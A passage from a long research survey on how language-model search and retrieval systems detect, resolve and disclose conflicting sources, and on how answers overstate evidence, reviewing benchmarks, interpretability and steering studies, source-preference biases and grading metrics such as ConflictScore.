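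*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested newer models on contradictions in personal information rather than in web pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly good at noticing conflicts but less consistent at acting on them, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more balanced between the two. A model that notices that sources disagree may still fail to tell the user.

### When a label hides a live dispute

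Under the taxonomy, a model should discard sources it considers false and give priority to the newest. If it labels a conflict wrongly, its answer omits the disagreement. The prompt that Cattan and colleagues used to classify conflicts contains such an error. Its example of misinformation is the question "What is the capital of Israel?", with Jerusalem treated as correct and Tel Aviv as incorrect. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem and calls the city its capital, but most countries don't recognise it as the capital and keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv. An answer can say this in one sentence. A model that follows the example would ignore the page naming Tel Aviv and leave out the dispute.

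Factual questions can have two well-supported answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 such questions, keeping only those for which they found authoritative sources for both answers. One is whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. When 32 models answered from parametric memory, the best recalled both answers for 52.4% of the questions. A model that remembers only one answer could easily mistake the other for misinformation.

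Calling a page outdated assumes that the fact has changed and that the newer page records the change. Sometimes the newer page counts differently or gives another organisation's figure. Khatri and colleagues found that removing publication dates barely affected how well models recognised outdated information. They suggest that models rely on the content, including phrases such as "former" or "as of". Relying on content often works, but it doesn't establish that one figure has replaced another.

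It is safer to call a figure outdated only if its publisher has replaced it or a known event has changed the answer. An answer should dismiss a source as false only if it can explain the error or cite strong independent evidence against the source. The error in the *Prison Break* example can be explained because the other page says the season ended on 30 May, so the mistaken source evidently confused the last episode with the first.

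Five examples are far too few to measure how well models handle misinformation. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same taxonomy in a benchmark of 736 queries, including 37 cases of misinformation. It also adds a response that the original lacks, declining to answer when the sources can't support any answer. Khatri and colleagues instead planted a false answer in one result for each of 96 queries without a conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered queries as misinformation and wrongly gave the same label to 3.1% of the unaltered ones.

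A model sometimes has to reject a source, because accepting a false one can make its answers much less accurate. In *DRNOISE* (2026), adding one plausible but misleading document lowered the accuracy of four research agents by 66 to 88 percentage points. All four had done well without it.

### Equal space for unequal evidence

False balance means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one of them. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to the journalistic ideal of presenting both sides, which suits matters of opinion but not checkable facts. For example, an answer about whether vaccines cause autism can mention that some people believe they do, but it should say that large studies have found no link.

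The expected response to conflicting opinions is a neutral summary of each view, with no guidance on how much weight each one deserves. The judge in CONFLICTS can't assess the weighting, because it is given the question and the answer but not the sources. An answer that gave one paragraph to a large clinical trial and another to a blog could pass. For the question about fasting and diabetes, the evidence comes from "a few small human studies", according to one retrieved page. An answer should include that detail because it helps the reader judge how far to trust the reported benefits.

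Attempts to correct one-sided answers can add to the problem. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tests a prompt that tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. This is good advice if it means holding both sides to the same standard, but a model might think it means giving them equal weight. The prompt also tells the model to reflect disagreement if a question is genuinely contested, so its effect depends heavily on whether the model can recognise which questions are contested.

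Counting sources doesn't solve this. For each claim, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues divide the number of documents that contradict it by the number that either support or contradict it. If nine documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the result is 0.1, whether that one is a careful study or a conspiracy website. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting sources by reliability.

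It is less clear how often models produce false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether several models resort to it when users express scepticism about science. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, it was not the main way the models failed. This is reassuring about pressure from users, but it may not apply when search results disagree.

### How readers respond to disagreement

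Readers seem to notice when information conflicts. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw user reviews together with an AI-generated summary. When the reviews and summary agreed, 89.3% of participants said they had enough information, but only 80.6% did when the reviews and summary conflicted. In the conflicting cases, participants said they trusted the reviews more. Showing a conflict may leave some readers less satisfied, but wanting more information is a sensible reaction to conflicting evidence.

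Readers also want to know who is behind each piece of evidence. During early testing for *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants often said they needed the source's identity to judge whether to trust it. A phrase like "some sources say" leaves this out. Without other guidance, people may go by the number of sources. The crowd workers in the study by Liu, Ning and colleagues most often chose an answer because more of the search results supported it. This is risky when several pages copy the same press release.

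A citation marker can't replace the source's name. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked their own questions on a website and reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. So a reader might trust a one-sided answer because it has citations, without finding out what the other sources say.

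These studies suggest that an answer should say who disagrees, but none of them tests how well readers understand a cited answer that reports two conflicting figures. Developers would have to test which wording works best.

### Two official death tolls for one flood

Suppose a flood strikes a region in March, and a user asks how many people died. The interior ministry's page gives 214 deaths as of 20 March. The regional health authority's page gives 167 as of 18 March. The model has opened both pages, and neither mentions the other figure or gives a counting method.

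The taxonomy offers several ways to treat this. If the model considers the lower figure outdated because it is two days older, it will answer 214. It will give the same answer if it decides that the health authority is wrong. If the authority counts only deaths in hospital, the figures are complementary and can both be right. Nothing on the two pages establishes any of these explanations, so the model should treat the figures as conflicting findings and report both:

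> The interior ministry reports 214 deaths as of 20 March, and the regional health authority reports 167 as of 18 March. Neither explains how it counted.

Each figure should have its own citation to the page where the official body published it, not to a newspaper that repeated it. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals when sources conflicted, but a general preference for official sources can't settle which figure to use here, because both sources are official.

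The answer should leave open which figure is correct and why they differ. It should not average them to "about 190", because neither body published that number. Nachshoni and colleagues found that models sometimes average conflicting figures. "Between 167 and 214" is less misleading, but it implies that the true number lies in that range, and both counts could be too low if people are still missing. If the user needs a single statement, the model can say that both official counts are at least 167.

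New information can change the right answer. If the interior ministry corrects its figure to 198, that replaces its earlier 214 but still conflicts with the health authority's 167. If an independent review finds that the health authority stopped counting after the first two days, the answer should lead with the ministry's figure, cite the review and explain why the health authority's count is lower.

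## How models settle disagreements without saying so

When two sources disagree, a model can answer from one and leave out the other. This silent resolution does little harm if the omitted source is clearly outdated or mistaken, but if the dispute is unresolved, the reader will think a contested figure is settled.

When sources disagree, a model may detect the conflict, choose a side, and report the disagreement, but it can answer without doing all three. Suppose a model reads both the energy agency's 14% and the consumer association's 5%, and answers 14%. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the 5% or processed it and left it out. Developers need to know which happened, because improving how the model reads sources won't help if it already detects the conflict and doesn't mention it.

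### Inside a small model

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) looked for these events in the activations of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Each question came with two documents that gave incompatible answers. For example, one document dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985.

The researchers recorded activations in the middle of the model (layer 13 of 24) as it wrote its answer. They averaged the activations for answers that followed document 1, did the same for document 2, and subtracted the first average from the second to get a direction. Projecting the activations for a new answer onto this direction gives a number. The higher the number, the more those activations resemble the ones recorded for answers that followed document 2.

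On held-out questions, this number had an AUROC of 0.994, which means that a randomly chosen answer from document 2 had a 99.4% probability of getting a higher number than a randomly chosen answer from document 1. A number that couldn't distinguish the two documents would score 50%.

A high score is partly to be expected, because the researchers read the activations while the model was already writing the answer. But the number still tracked the chosen document when they swapped the order of the two, so it doesn't just encode position. The direction also affects the choice. In 200 test prompts, the model used document 2 for its answer 51.5% of the time. Adding the direction to the model's activations raised this rate to 74.7%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 32.2%. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

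The evidence that the model detects the conflict is less direct. The neurons that feed this direction contributed more strongly when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed or when there was only one document. The contradiction evidently changes the model's processing, but this doesn't show that the model has a clear internal signal that its sources disagree.

Assefa and Cho then told the model to point out any conflict between the documents. It did so in 529 of 1,500 answers (35.3%), leaving the question open in 336 and favouring one document in the other 193. Excluding 181 answers that broke off too early to classify, the rate was about 40%. Under the study's default prompt, which didn't ask the model to point out conflicts between documents, the rate was 10.9%.

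Whether the model would disclose a conflict was harder to predict from its activations. The best predictor used a later layer, before the answer began, and had an AUROC of only 0.77. Choosing an answer and disclosing the conflict therefore seem to be partly separate processes.

The researchers also tried to produce disclosure by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs. They tested this on 109 cases in which the model had ignored the instruction to disclose and could not have answered from memory. Combining a direction that encouraged disclosure with one that discouraged taking a side produced disclosure in 46 cases, while 56 answers stayed one-sided. In one case, the documents gave two dates for the first Pokémon game, 1996 and 1989. Without steering, the model answered 1989, which is wrong. With the disclosure direction alone, it gave both dates and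 said the documents could not settle which was right.

There is limited evidence that these results generalise. The direction for choosing a document also appeared in Gemma 3 1B, with an AUROC of 0.98, but adding it changed only 28 of 960 answers. The researchers tried disclosure steering only on the Qwen model. Both models are very small by current standards, and a larger one may represent a choice between sources differently, so the 35.3% should not be used as an estimate for a commercial search tool. The gap between recognising and disclosing a conflict is more likely to be general, since Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) also found one for conflicting instructions in *Silent Arbitration*. Five small and mid-sized models recognised those conflicts in 72% of direct checks but disclosed them in 22% of answers.

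### Do larger models mention the other answer?

In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2. They added contradictory sentences to two real news articles. For example, one sentence might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, while the other might name John Ashwren. The model received these two articles along with others and had to name the singer.

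With about 1,000 words of articles to read, GPT-5.2 never gave both names in its 2,400 answers, and no model did so more than 23 times. With 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names 13 times.

However, the prompt told the models to answer with only the full name. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers to the short texts (37%), and GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, did so in 12%. The instruction therefore explains a good part of why the models didn't mention the disagreement, though GPT-5.2 still gave a single name 63% of the time without it. People impose the same restriction when they ask for "just the number".

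Östling and Kurfalı describe this as a failure to detect conflicts, but they recorded only what the models wrote. The jump from 0% to 37% suggests that GPT-5.2 often had both names available and left one out. Östling and Kurfalı also ran the models with as little reasoning as possible. They cite other work in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

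### What decides which answer wins

If a model gives only one answer, the reader depends on how it chose. *Whose Facts Win?* measured how much a source's identity influenced the choices of 13 open models. The study used pairs of tables about invented people, companies and places. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between their answers. Because the facts were invented, the model could not rely on memory.

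The researchers compared the probability of answer A before and after they named the sources:

preference = *P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources named).

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources. If attributing A to a government agency and answer B to a social-media user raises that probability to 0.62, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The study averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs and showed each pair in both orders, since models often favour whichever answer comes first.

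Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social-media users. All 13 models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

The models seldom declined to choose. When they had the option "Can't be answered" and the sources weren't named, the average probability they gave it ranged from 0.2% for two OLMo-2 models to 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B. Seven of the 13 models gave it less than 3%. Declining was the right response, because nothing in two unattributed tables shows which is correct. Naming the sources made little difference to most models.

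Repetition could overturn the preference for governments. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media, and presented that claim in three ways:

| Presentation of the social-media claim | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

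Every model switched to the social-media claim when it appeared in two identical tables, even when both tables came from the same user. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect, and the models still preferred the government source. They were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people behind it. A claim could gain weight in the same way when five websites copy one press release.

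Telling the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B with two copies of the model. The original copy stays fixed and receives each pair of tables once. The trained copy receives the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated, and learns to match the original's probabilities. Training minimises

0.2 × *D*(original, trained without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(original, trained with repetition),

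where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger weight is on ignoring the repetition, and the smaller one keeps the model's other preferences in place.

The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, worked well on new facts and new types of source. When a government table competed with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%, while the preference for the government fell only from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in a test this simple. Real pages repeat a claim in different words, and nobody has shown that the training works on them. The trained model chooses more consistently, but it still answers only A or B, so its answer doesn't show that it chose between conflicting sources.

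The language of a source also affects which answer a model gives. Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two contradictory sentences and their articles, leaving everything else the same. A model that named the singer from the English article both times was following the language rather than the name. At every length of text, the models tended to pass over information in Russian. Poor comprehension doesn't explain this, because they could find the same kind of fact when all the articles were in Russian. With the longest texts, they also tended to favour Chinese.

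Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but this seems to be an arithmetic slip. They compare the count for one pair of languages with 1,200, the total number of comparisons for all ten pairs, but each pair had only 120. With the longest texts, GPT-5 mini followed the language in 97 of 120 comparisons between English and Russian, and chose English in 93 of them. Across all ten pairs, the share of comparisons in which the model followed the language ranged from 10% to 54% depending on the model, with GPT-5.2 the highest. Some of these cases will be chance effects of rearranging the text, but language clearly matters more than the paper suggests.

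Many models also favoured articles in the language of the question. When language decided the answer, GPT-5 mini chose the Russian article over the others 60% of the time if the question was in Russian, and at most 5% of the time otherwise. Two people who ask the same question in different languages could therefore get different answers from the same articles, with no sign that the articles disagree.

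Research agents also seem to be swayed by how directly a page answers the question. In *DRNOISE*, the records containing the true answer were always available, but the misleading document, unlike the records, stated an answer outright. The agents did not consistently check that answer against the records.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

An ordinary support check doesn't detect when a model settles a disagreement between sources without saying so, because a claim passes if any source backs it. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking Perplexity in September 2025 whether we should all get vaccinated. It retrieved several reliable documents with differing views but answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies.

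Their ConflictScore compares each claim with every document separately. For a given claim, *D*⁺ is the set of documents that support it and *D*⁻ is the set that contradict it. There are two measures, both better when lower:

- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that have at least one document in *D*⁺ and at least one in *D*⁻.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is the average over all claims of |*D*⁻| / (|*D*⁺| + |*D*⁻|), where the bars mean the number of documents in the set.

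In the paper's main example, an answer contains six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so it scores a perfect 1.0 on an ordinary support metric. But documents also contradict four of the claims, so the count score is 4/6, or 0.67. The ratio score, which averages the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim, is 0.38. The two uncontested claims contribute zero to that average, so the contested four must average about 0.57, meaning that more than half of the relevant documents contradicted a typical contested claim.

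A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, which rewards careful wording. For example, if a claim says that vaccination is recommended for most people but not for those with certain allergies, documents on both sides can count as supporting it, with none contradicting it.

When models wrote reports on contested topics, detailed instructions to hedge, attribute statements and point out conflicts barely changed the count scores of the two GPT-5.4 models. The same instructions made Qwen3-32B's score worse, raising it from 0.539 to 0.558, whereas a brief instruction to hedge lowered it to 0.520.

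ConflictScore can give too poor a score to reports that attribute each conflicting figure to its source, so the prompts may have worked better than the scores suggest. But a report that avoided every contested subject would get a perfect score of zero. ConflictScore is therefore useful for finding claims to inspect, but a low score doesn't show that a report discloses disagreement.

### Remedies that pick an answer

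Developers have proposed many systems for handling conflicts between sources. Some are meant to give the right answer more often and others to show the reader the disagreement, though a system's name doesn't always make its purpose clear.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Transparent Conflict Resolution, which deals mainly with conflicts between a retrieved passage and the model's memory. The system calculates how closely the passage matches the question in topic, how factually consistent the two are, and how likely the model is to know the answer already. It then feeds these three numbers to the model along with the question. The method is transparent in that a developer can inspect the numbers, but the reader gets an ordinary answer.

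On real questions with one web page as the source, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B to 54.8%, compared with 51.2% for the best competing method. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 0.2 points. It is unclear whether the method also resists misleading passages, because the abstract and the results table conflict. According to the abstract, the rate at which such passages overrode the model's correct knowledge fell by 29.3 points. But in the table, where lower is supposed to be better, one typical comparison gives 61.9 for the method and 19.5 for plain prompting.

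ConflictScore can serve the same purpose. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, checked the answers for conflicting evidence, and let the models try again with the results. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by less for three other models. Counting sources sometimes misled the models. One correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents described chewing as illegal.

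*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MADAM-RAG, that shows some conflicts and hides others. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator, which is another call to the same model, summarises the answers. The copies then receive the summary and may defend or revise their answers over several rounds.

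When the copies are asked when Michael Jordan was born, they find 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor of the same name, and 1998 in a document with planted misinformation. The final answer gives 1963 and 1956 with an explanation, and leaves out 1998. Each copy reads only one document at first, so the professor's single page isn't overlooked among several about the basketball player.

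With Llama 3.3 70B, this improved accuracy on ambiguous questions by 11.4 points over an earlier method for filtering conflicting sources. On the team's harder test, which mixes ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant pages, the best existing method scored only 32.6% on exact match.

The system is right to drop the year 1998, because the researchers made it up. But the reader would see the same kind of answer if the system had dropped a genuine finding. If MADAM-RAG treated the regional health authority's count of 167 flood deaths as a mistake, it would report only the interior ministry's 214.

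### Remedies that show the conflict

*ConflictRAG* provides the clearest evidence that a system can become far less open about conflicts while its accuracy hardly changes. Its system checks the retrieved documents in pairs, classifies any conflict, picks the most credible source for factual ones and adds a note about the disagreement. When the researchers removed only the notes, a judge's rating of the answers' transparency fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5, while correctness fell from 71.4% to 70.1%.

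Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, calculate how much the sources disagree and use the result to decide what kind of answer to give. Each passage divides a weight of 1 between the answers it supports and an undecided remainder. Suppose the ministry's passage puts 0.8 on 214 deaths and leaves 0.2 undecided, while the health authority's puts 0.8 on 167 and also leaves 0.2 undecided. The conflict between them is the product of the weights on the incompatible answers:

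*K* = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The system's uncertainty is the product of the undecided parts plus 60% of the conflict:

*U* = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.424.

If *U* is below 0.35, the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it describes the disagreement, and at 0.65 or above, it declines to give a definite answer. In this example, it would report both death tolls. The classical rule for combining such weights discards the conflict and rescales the remaining weights. That would give *U* = 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11, so the system would answer directly.

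The formula is still vulnerable to repetition. Suppose a third page copies the figure of 167. If the system adds that page last, *U* falls to 0.22, and the system answers 167 without mentioning the ministry's count. If it combines the two pages with 167 first and then adds the ministry's count, *U* is 0.47, and the system describes the conflict. Whether the reader learns of the conflict could thus depend on the order in which the system combines the pages.

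In tests with Llama-3 models, the system matched the expected answer on 53.8% of ordinary questions, about the same as the 54.1% for Corrective RAG, a method that checks the quality of retrieved pages. On a separate set with ambiguous or unreliable evidence, it explicitly described the disagreement in 51.2% of conflicting cases, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG and 12.1% for a system that just passes the pages to the model. But it also declined to answer more often on that set, 39.2% of the time compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG.

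### Why a good accuracy score can hide silence

Most tests of question answering compare the model's answer with a single reference answer, so a model could score 100% without ever disclosing that its sources conflict. For example, if the reference answer for the year of the first Pokémon game is 1996, a model gets full marks for "1996" whether or not it mentions that another source gives 1989.

Real systems sometimes choose the wrong source. ConflictRAG's method for choosing the most credible source agreed with human judgement in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, so at that rate about 17 of every 100 choices would be wrong. Readers who get one of those wrong answers can see that there is something to check only if it mentions the other source, but the accuracy score is the same whether it does or not.

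Accuracy tests can discourage models from disclosing that sources disagree. Under exact match, a response that gives both 1996 and 1989 fails if the reference answer is just 1996. Developers who train a model on such a score would reward it for leaving out 1989.

A system with a good enough method for choosing between sources may not need to disclose a disagreement when the sources contain enough evidence to identify the error, as they do for an outdated page. But in the flood case, neither official page explains how it counted, so no method could reliably choose between them. A test that needs one correct answer would have to leave that question out, so a system could do very well on the test without ever having to report a disagreement it couldn't settle.

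## Testing for claims that go beyond the evidence

An answer can mislead readers even when it rests on a single, uncontradicted source. The model may make a careful finding stronger, broader or more certain than the evidence allows, which is called overstatement. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RIGOURATE*, a study of exaggeration in research papers, that overstated claims are rarely false outright.

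Suppose a search returns a page with this sentence:

> Among 120 adults over 65, the drug was associated with 12% less reported pain over six weeks.

A model that writes "the drug had no serious side effects" has fabricated a claim, because the page doesn't mention side effects. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, treats fabrication as a failure of its own and found it to be a leading problem in about 1,000 research reports. A model that writes "the study lasted less than two months" has made a legitimate inference, because six weeks guarantees it. An overstatement starts from something the page does contain and stretches it. Each of these claims changes one thing:

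| What changes | Claim | Would a yes-or-no support check pass it? |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Among adults, the drug was associated with 12% less reported pain over six weeks. | Probably, because the claim only drops words |
| Causation | Among 120 adults over 65, the drug reduced reported pain by 12% over six weeks. | Probably, because the wording is so close |
| Size | Among 120 adults over 65, the drug was associated with dramatically less reported pain over six weeks. | Perhaps, because "dramatically" has no fixed threshold |
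| Duration | Among 120 adults over 65, the drug was associated with 12% less reported pain in the long term. | Probably not, because six weeks plainly isn't long |
| Certainty | A study of 120 adults over 65 proved beyond doubt that the drug was associated with 12% less reported pain over six weeks. | Probably, because every fact matches |

The last column is a prediction, not a measurement, based on the assumption that a checker notices an added detail more easily than a missing qualifier. If the fourth claim only left out "over six weeks", it would probably pass too.

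Checking for contradictions catches even fewer overstated claims. In *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark of research summaries at several lengths, all five models had contradiction rates of at most 0.4%. This suggests that the models rarely reverse findings, but a summary can drop every qualifier without contradicting its source.

### Overgeneralised science summaries

The best-known study of the problem is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full articles that the models had summarised. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

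- from a specific group to a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- from the past tense to the present;
- from describing a result to recommending an action.

A summary was counted as overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion of this kind and the original had none. The table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts. The last column covers the reverse error, where the summary was narrower than the original.

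| Model | Broader, simple prompt | Broader, told to avoid inaccuracies | Narrower, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% | 2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% | 3% |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made three of these four worse. Nobody knows why.

The study's most quoted figure is that model summaries were nearly five times as likely as medical experts' summaries to contain broad conclusions. This figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. For example, the odds ratio for Llama 3.3 70B compared with the original abstracts was 39, but with the simple prompt, the share of medical texts with a broad conclusion rose from 20% to 89%, which is about four and a half times as high.

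The count also mixes serious distortions with trivial ones. One original text reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called dulaglutide an "effective and safe treatment option" for them, which adds a claim about safety and drops the time limit. But the count also includes a DeepSeek summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" in an otherwise faithful sentence about weight-loss surgery. In all eight conditions that Peters and Chin-Yee report for the older models, the number of overgeneralisations equals the number of changes from past to present tense, so tense may largely determine the totals.

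The researchers have no separate category for summaries that turn an association into a cause. ChatGPT-4o changed factors "associated with" a lower risk of diabetes into choices that lower the risk, and the researchers list this as a change of tense. The 71% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a summary would seriously mislead a doctor.

No one seems to have published a direct replication on current models. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that models rated broad scientific statements higher than laypeople or experts did, and suggests that this may be why models write so many of them. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested certainty, which Peters and Chin-Yee did not. Most of its models made text more certain when they rephrased it. Qwen3 8B, for example, turned a radiologist's tentative impression into a definite finding. In medical texts, the shifts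 grew with repeated rephrasing, which is a concern for research agents that pass summaries to one another.

### Graded labels

A grader with four labels can separate overstatements from both accurate claims and inventions:

1. Split the answer into claims and find the passage closest to each one.
2. If no passage addresses the claim, label it "not covered".
3. If a passage rules the claim out, label it "contradicted".
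4. Otherwise, write down the strongest statement the passage allows about population, causation, size, duration and certainty.
5. Label the claim "supported" if it stays within all five limits and "overstated" if it exceeds any of them, and record which.

Writing down the limits first makes it harder to accept a claim just because it sounds like the passage. The claim about long-term pain is overstated rather than contradicted, because the page doesn't rule out a longer effect. To check certainty, a judge can answer narrow questions like the six in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026). One is whether a summary drops words such as "may", and another is whether it presents a preliminary finding as an established fact.

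The labels depend on how much the grader reads. If the study's authors mention elsewhere that most participants also took another painkiller, a grader who reads only the results will miss it. The labels also won't show that another source contradicts the claim unless the grader compares the claim with every retrieved source.

Automatic checkers do poorly on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC contest for fact-checking software scored above 0.1 on such claims.

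Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, applied similar labels to 612 claims from reports that Gemini, Llama and Qwen had written about the contents of two phones. They labelled 424 claims supported, 163 unsupported, four contradicted, and four overstated or incomplete, and excluded the other 17. Overstatement may have been rare because phone records contain times and file names, which are harder to exaggerate than a study's conclusions.

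### Scoring how far a claim is overstated

Overstatement is a matter of degree, so James and colleagues replace the labels with a score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models scored each claim against evidence from the body of the paper, with and without its peer reviews. Including a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average.

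Two people rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the scores from the panel of eight models was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thirty claims are weak evidence that the panel scores claims as people do. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to predict the panel's scores, which raised its agreement with the panel from 0.32 to 0.58. The best model without this training reached 0.49. Because the small model learned from the panel's own scores, this mostly shows that it can imitate the panel.

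The trained model was off by 0.15 on average, so it can't reliably tell a claim that should score 0.2 from one that should score 0.35. It is more useful for finding claims that a person should examine, as James and colleagues also recommend.

### Errors in research reports

A claim in a long research report may draw on several papers, so comparing it with one cited page isn't always enough. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, check such claims against the wider scientific literature. They sort errors by the stage of the work at which they arise:

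- Collection errors include invented references and citations of the wrong paper.
- Analysis errors include misread evidence, reversed cause and effect, and separate facts merged into one misleading claim.
- Generalisation errors include extending a finding to another field and dropping qualifiers.

Overstatement belongs mainly to the last group. To see how well people spot these errors, Huang and colleagues planted them in sentences from real reports and hid those sentences among claims that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. Of 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error. The specialists labelled 60.8% of the 143 correctly and got 56 wrong. Only 23 claims had no planted error, so the specialists must have mislabelled at least 33 of the 120 that did. After three rounds of reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and evidence, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

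Apart from the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in the benchmark's test set were unsupported. This is probably higher than the rate for a whole report, because the researchers chose important and risky claims. It also doesn't measure how common overstatement is. When Huang and colleagues score AI checkers, they merge "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported", so a lost qualifier counts the same as an invented reference. The best checker, their own system running on GPT-5, was right 87.2% of the time.

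### Weakening the source

Instead of judging each claim separately, a tester can change the strength of the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it:

1. Write two versions of the source that differ in one respect. In the stronger version, the researchers assign the 120 adults at random to the drug or a placebo, and the drug "reduced" pain by 12%. The weaker version is the original sentence.
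2. Ask the model the same question several times with each version.
3. Have a grader who doesn't know which version the model read rate how strong each answer is.
4. Compare the ratings.

If the model writes "the drug reduces pain" both times, it is ignoring how the researchers designed the study.

The grader has to check both that the model's claim weakens when the evidence does and that each answer stays within what its source justifies. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, the stronger source justifies a claim rated 3 for strength and the weaker source justifies a 1. A model whose answers rate 4 and 2 weakens its claim by the right amount but overstates the evidence both times.

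What a model remembers from training can also interfere with the test. A model that knows of ten other trials of the drug may have good reason to remain confident when the evidence on one page becomes weaker. Testers can use an invented drug, or first ask the question without any documents, as *RAG-Stress* (2026) did. But *RAG-Stress*, like Abbas and colleagues, replaced the answer in the passage with a false one, so its test measures whether the model follows the source, not whether it stays as cautious as the source.

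In a small case study, James and colleagues instead kept the evidence fixed and reworded a claim. A version that claimed to "formally prove" a result scored 0.85, and one that began "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The cautious version also claimed less, so wording alone doesn't account for the whole difference.

### Can models grade the evidence themselves?

A model can match its wording to the evidence only if it represents how strong the evidence is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested this on 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models read short medical claims, each with evidence graded on a four-level scale from high to very low. Tayebi Arasteh used a simple classifier to try to predict the grade from each model's activations, and separately asked the models to state it.

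| Measure (median across models) | Classifier reading the activations | Grade the model stated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grade | 47.1% | 22.2% |
| Rank correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | −0.03 |

Examples in the prompt barely helped. The data don't support the conclusion that the models correctly assess how strong the evidence is but leave that assessment out of their answers.

The paper compares the 47.1% with a chance rate of 25%. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low", so a classifier that always answered "low" would be right 48.5% of the time. The classifier could learn from its training data how common each grade was, but the models did not have this information. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and they show a real difference.

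The signal seems shallow. Tayebi Arasteh found that it came largely from the words in the claim and did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, where the grade reflected how well the researchers had guarded against bias. The models were given only the claim, not the trial, so they had little to base a grade on. A system that answers from retrieved sources often has access to the study's methods and may do better. Tayebi Arasteh's results are still a good reason not to ask these models to grade a claim without the study behind it.

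### Removing the decisive passage

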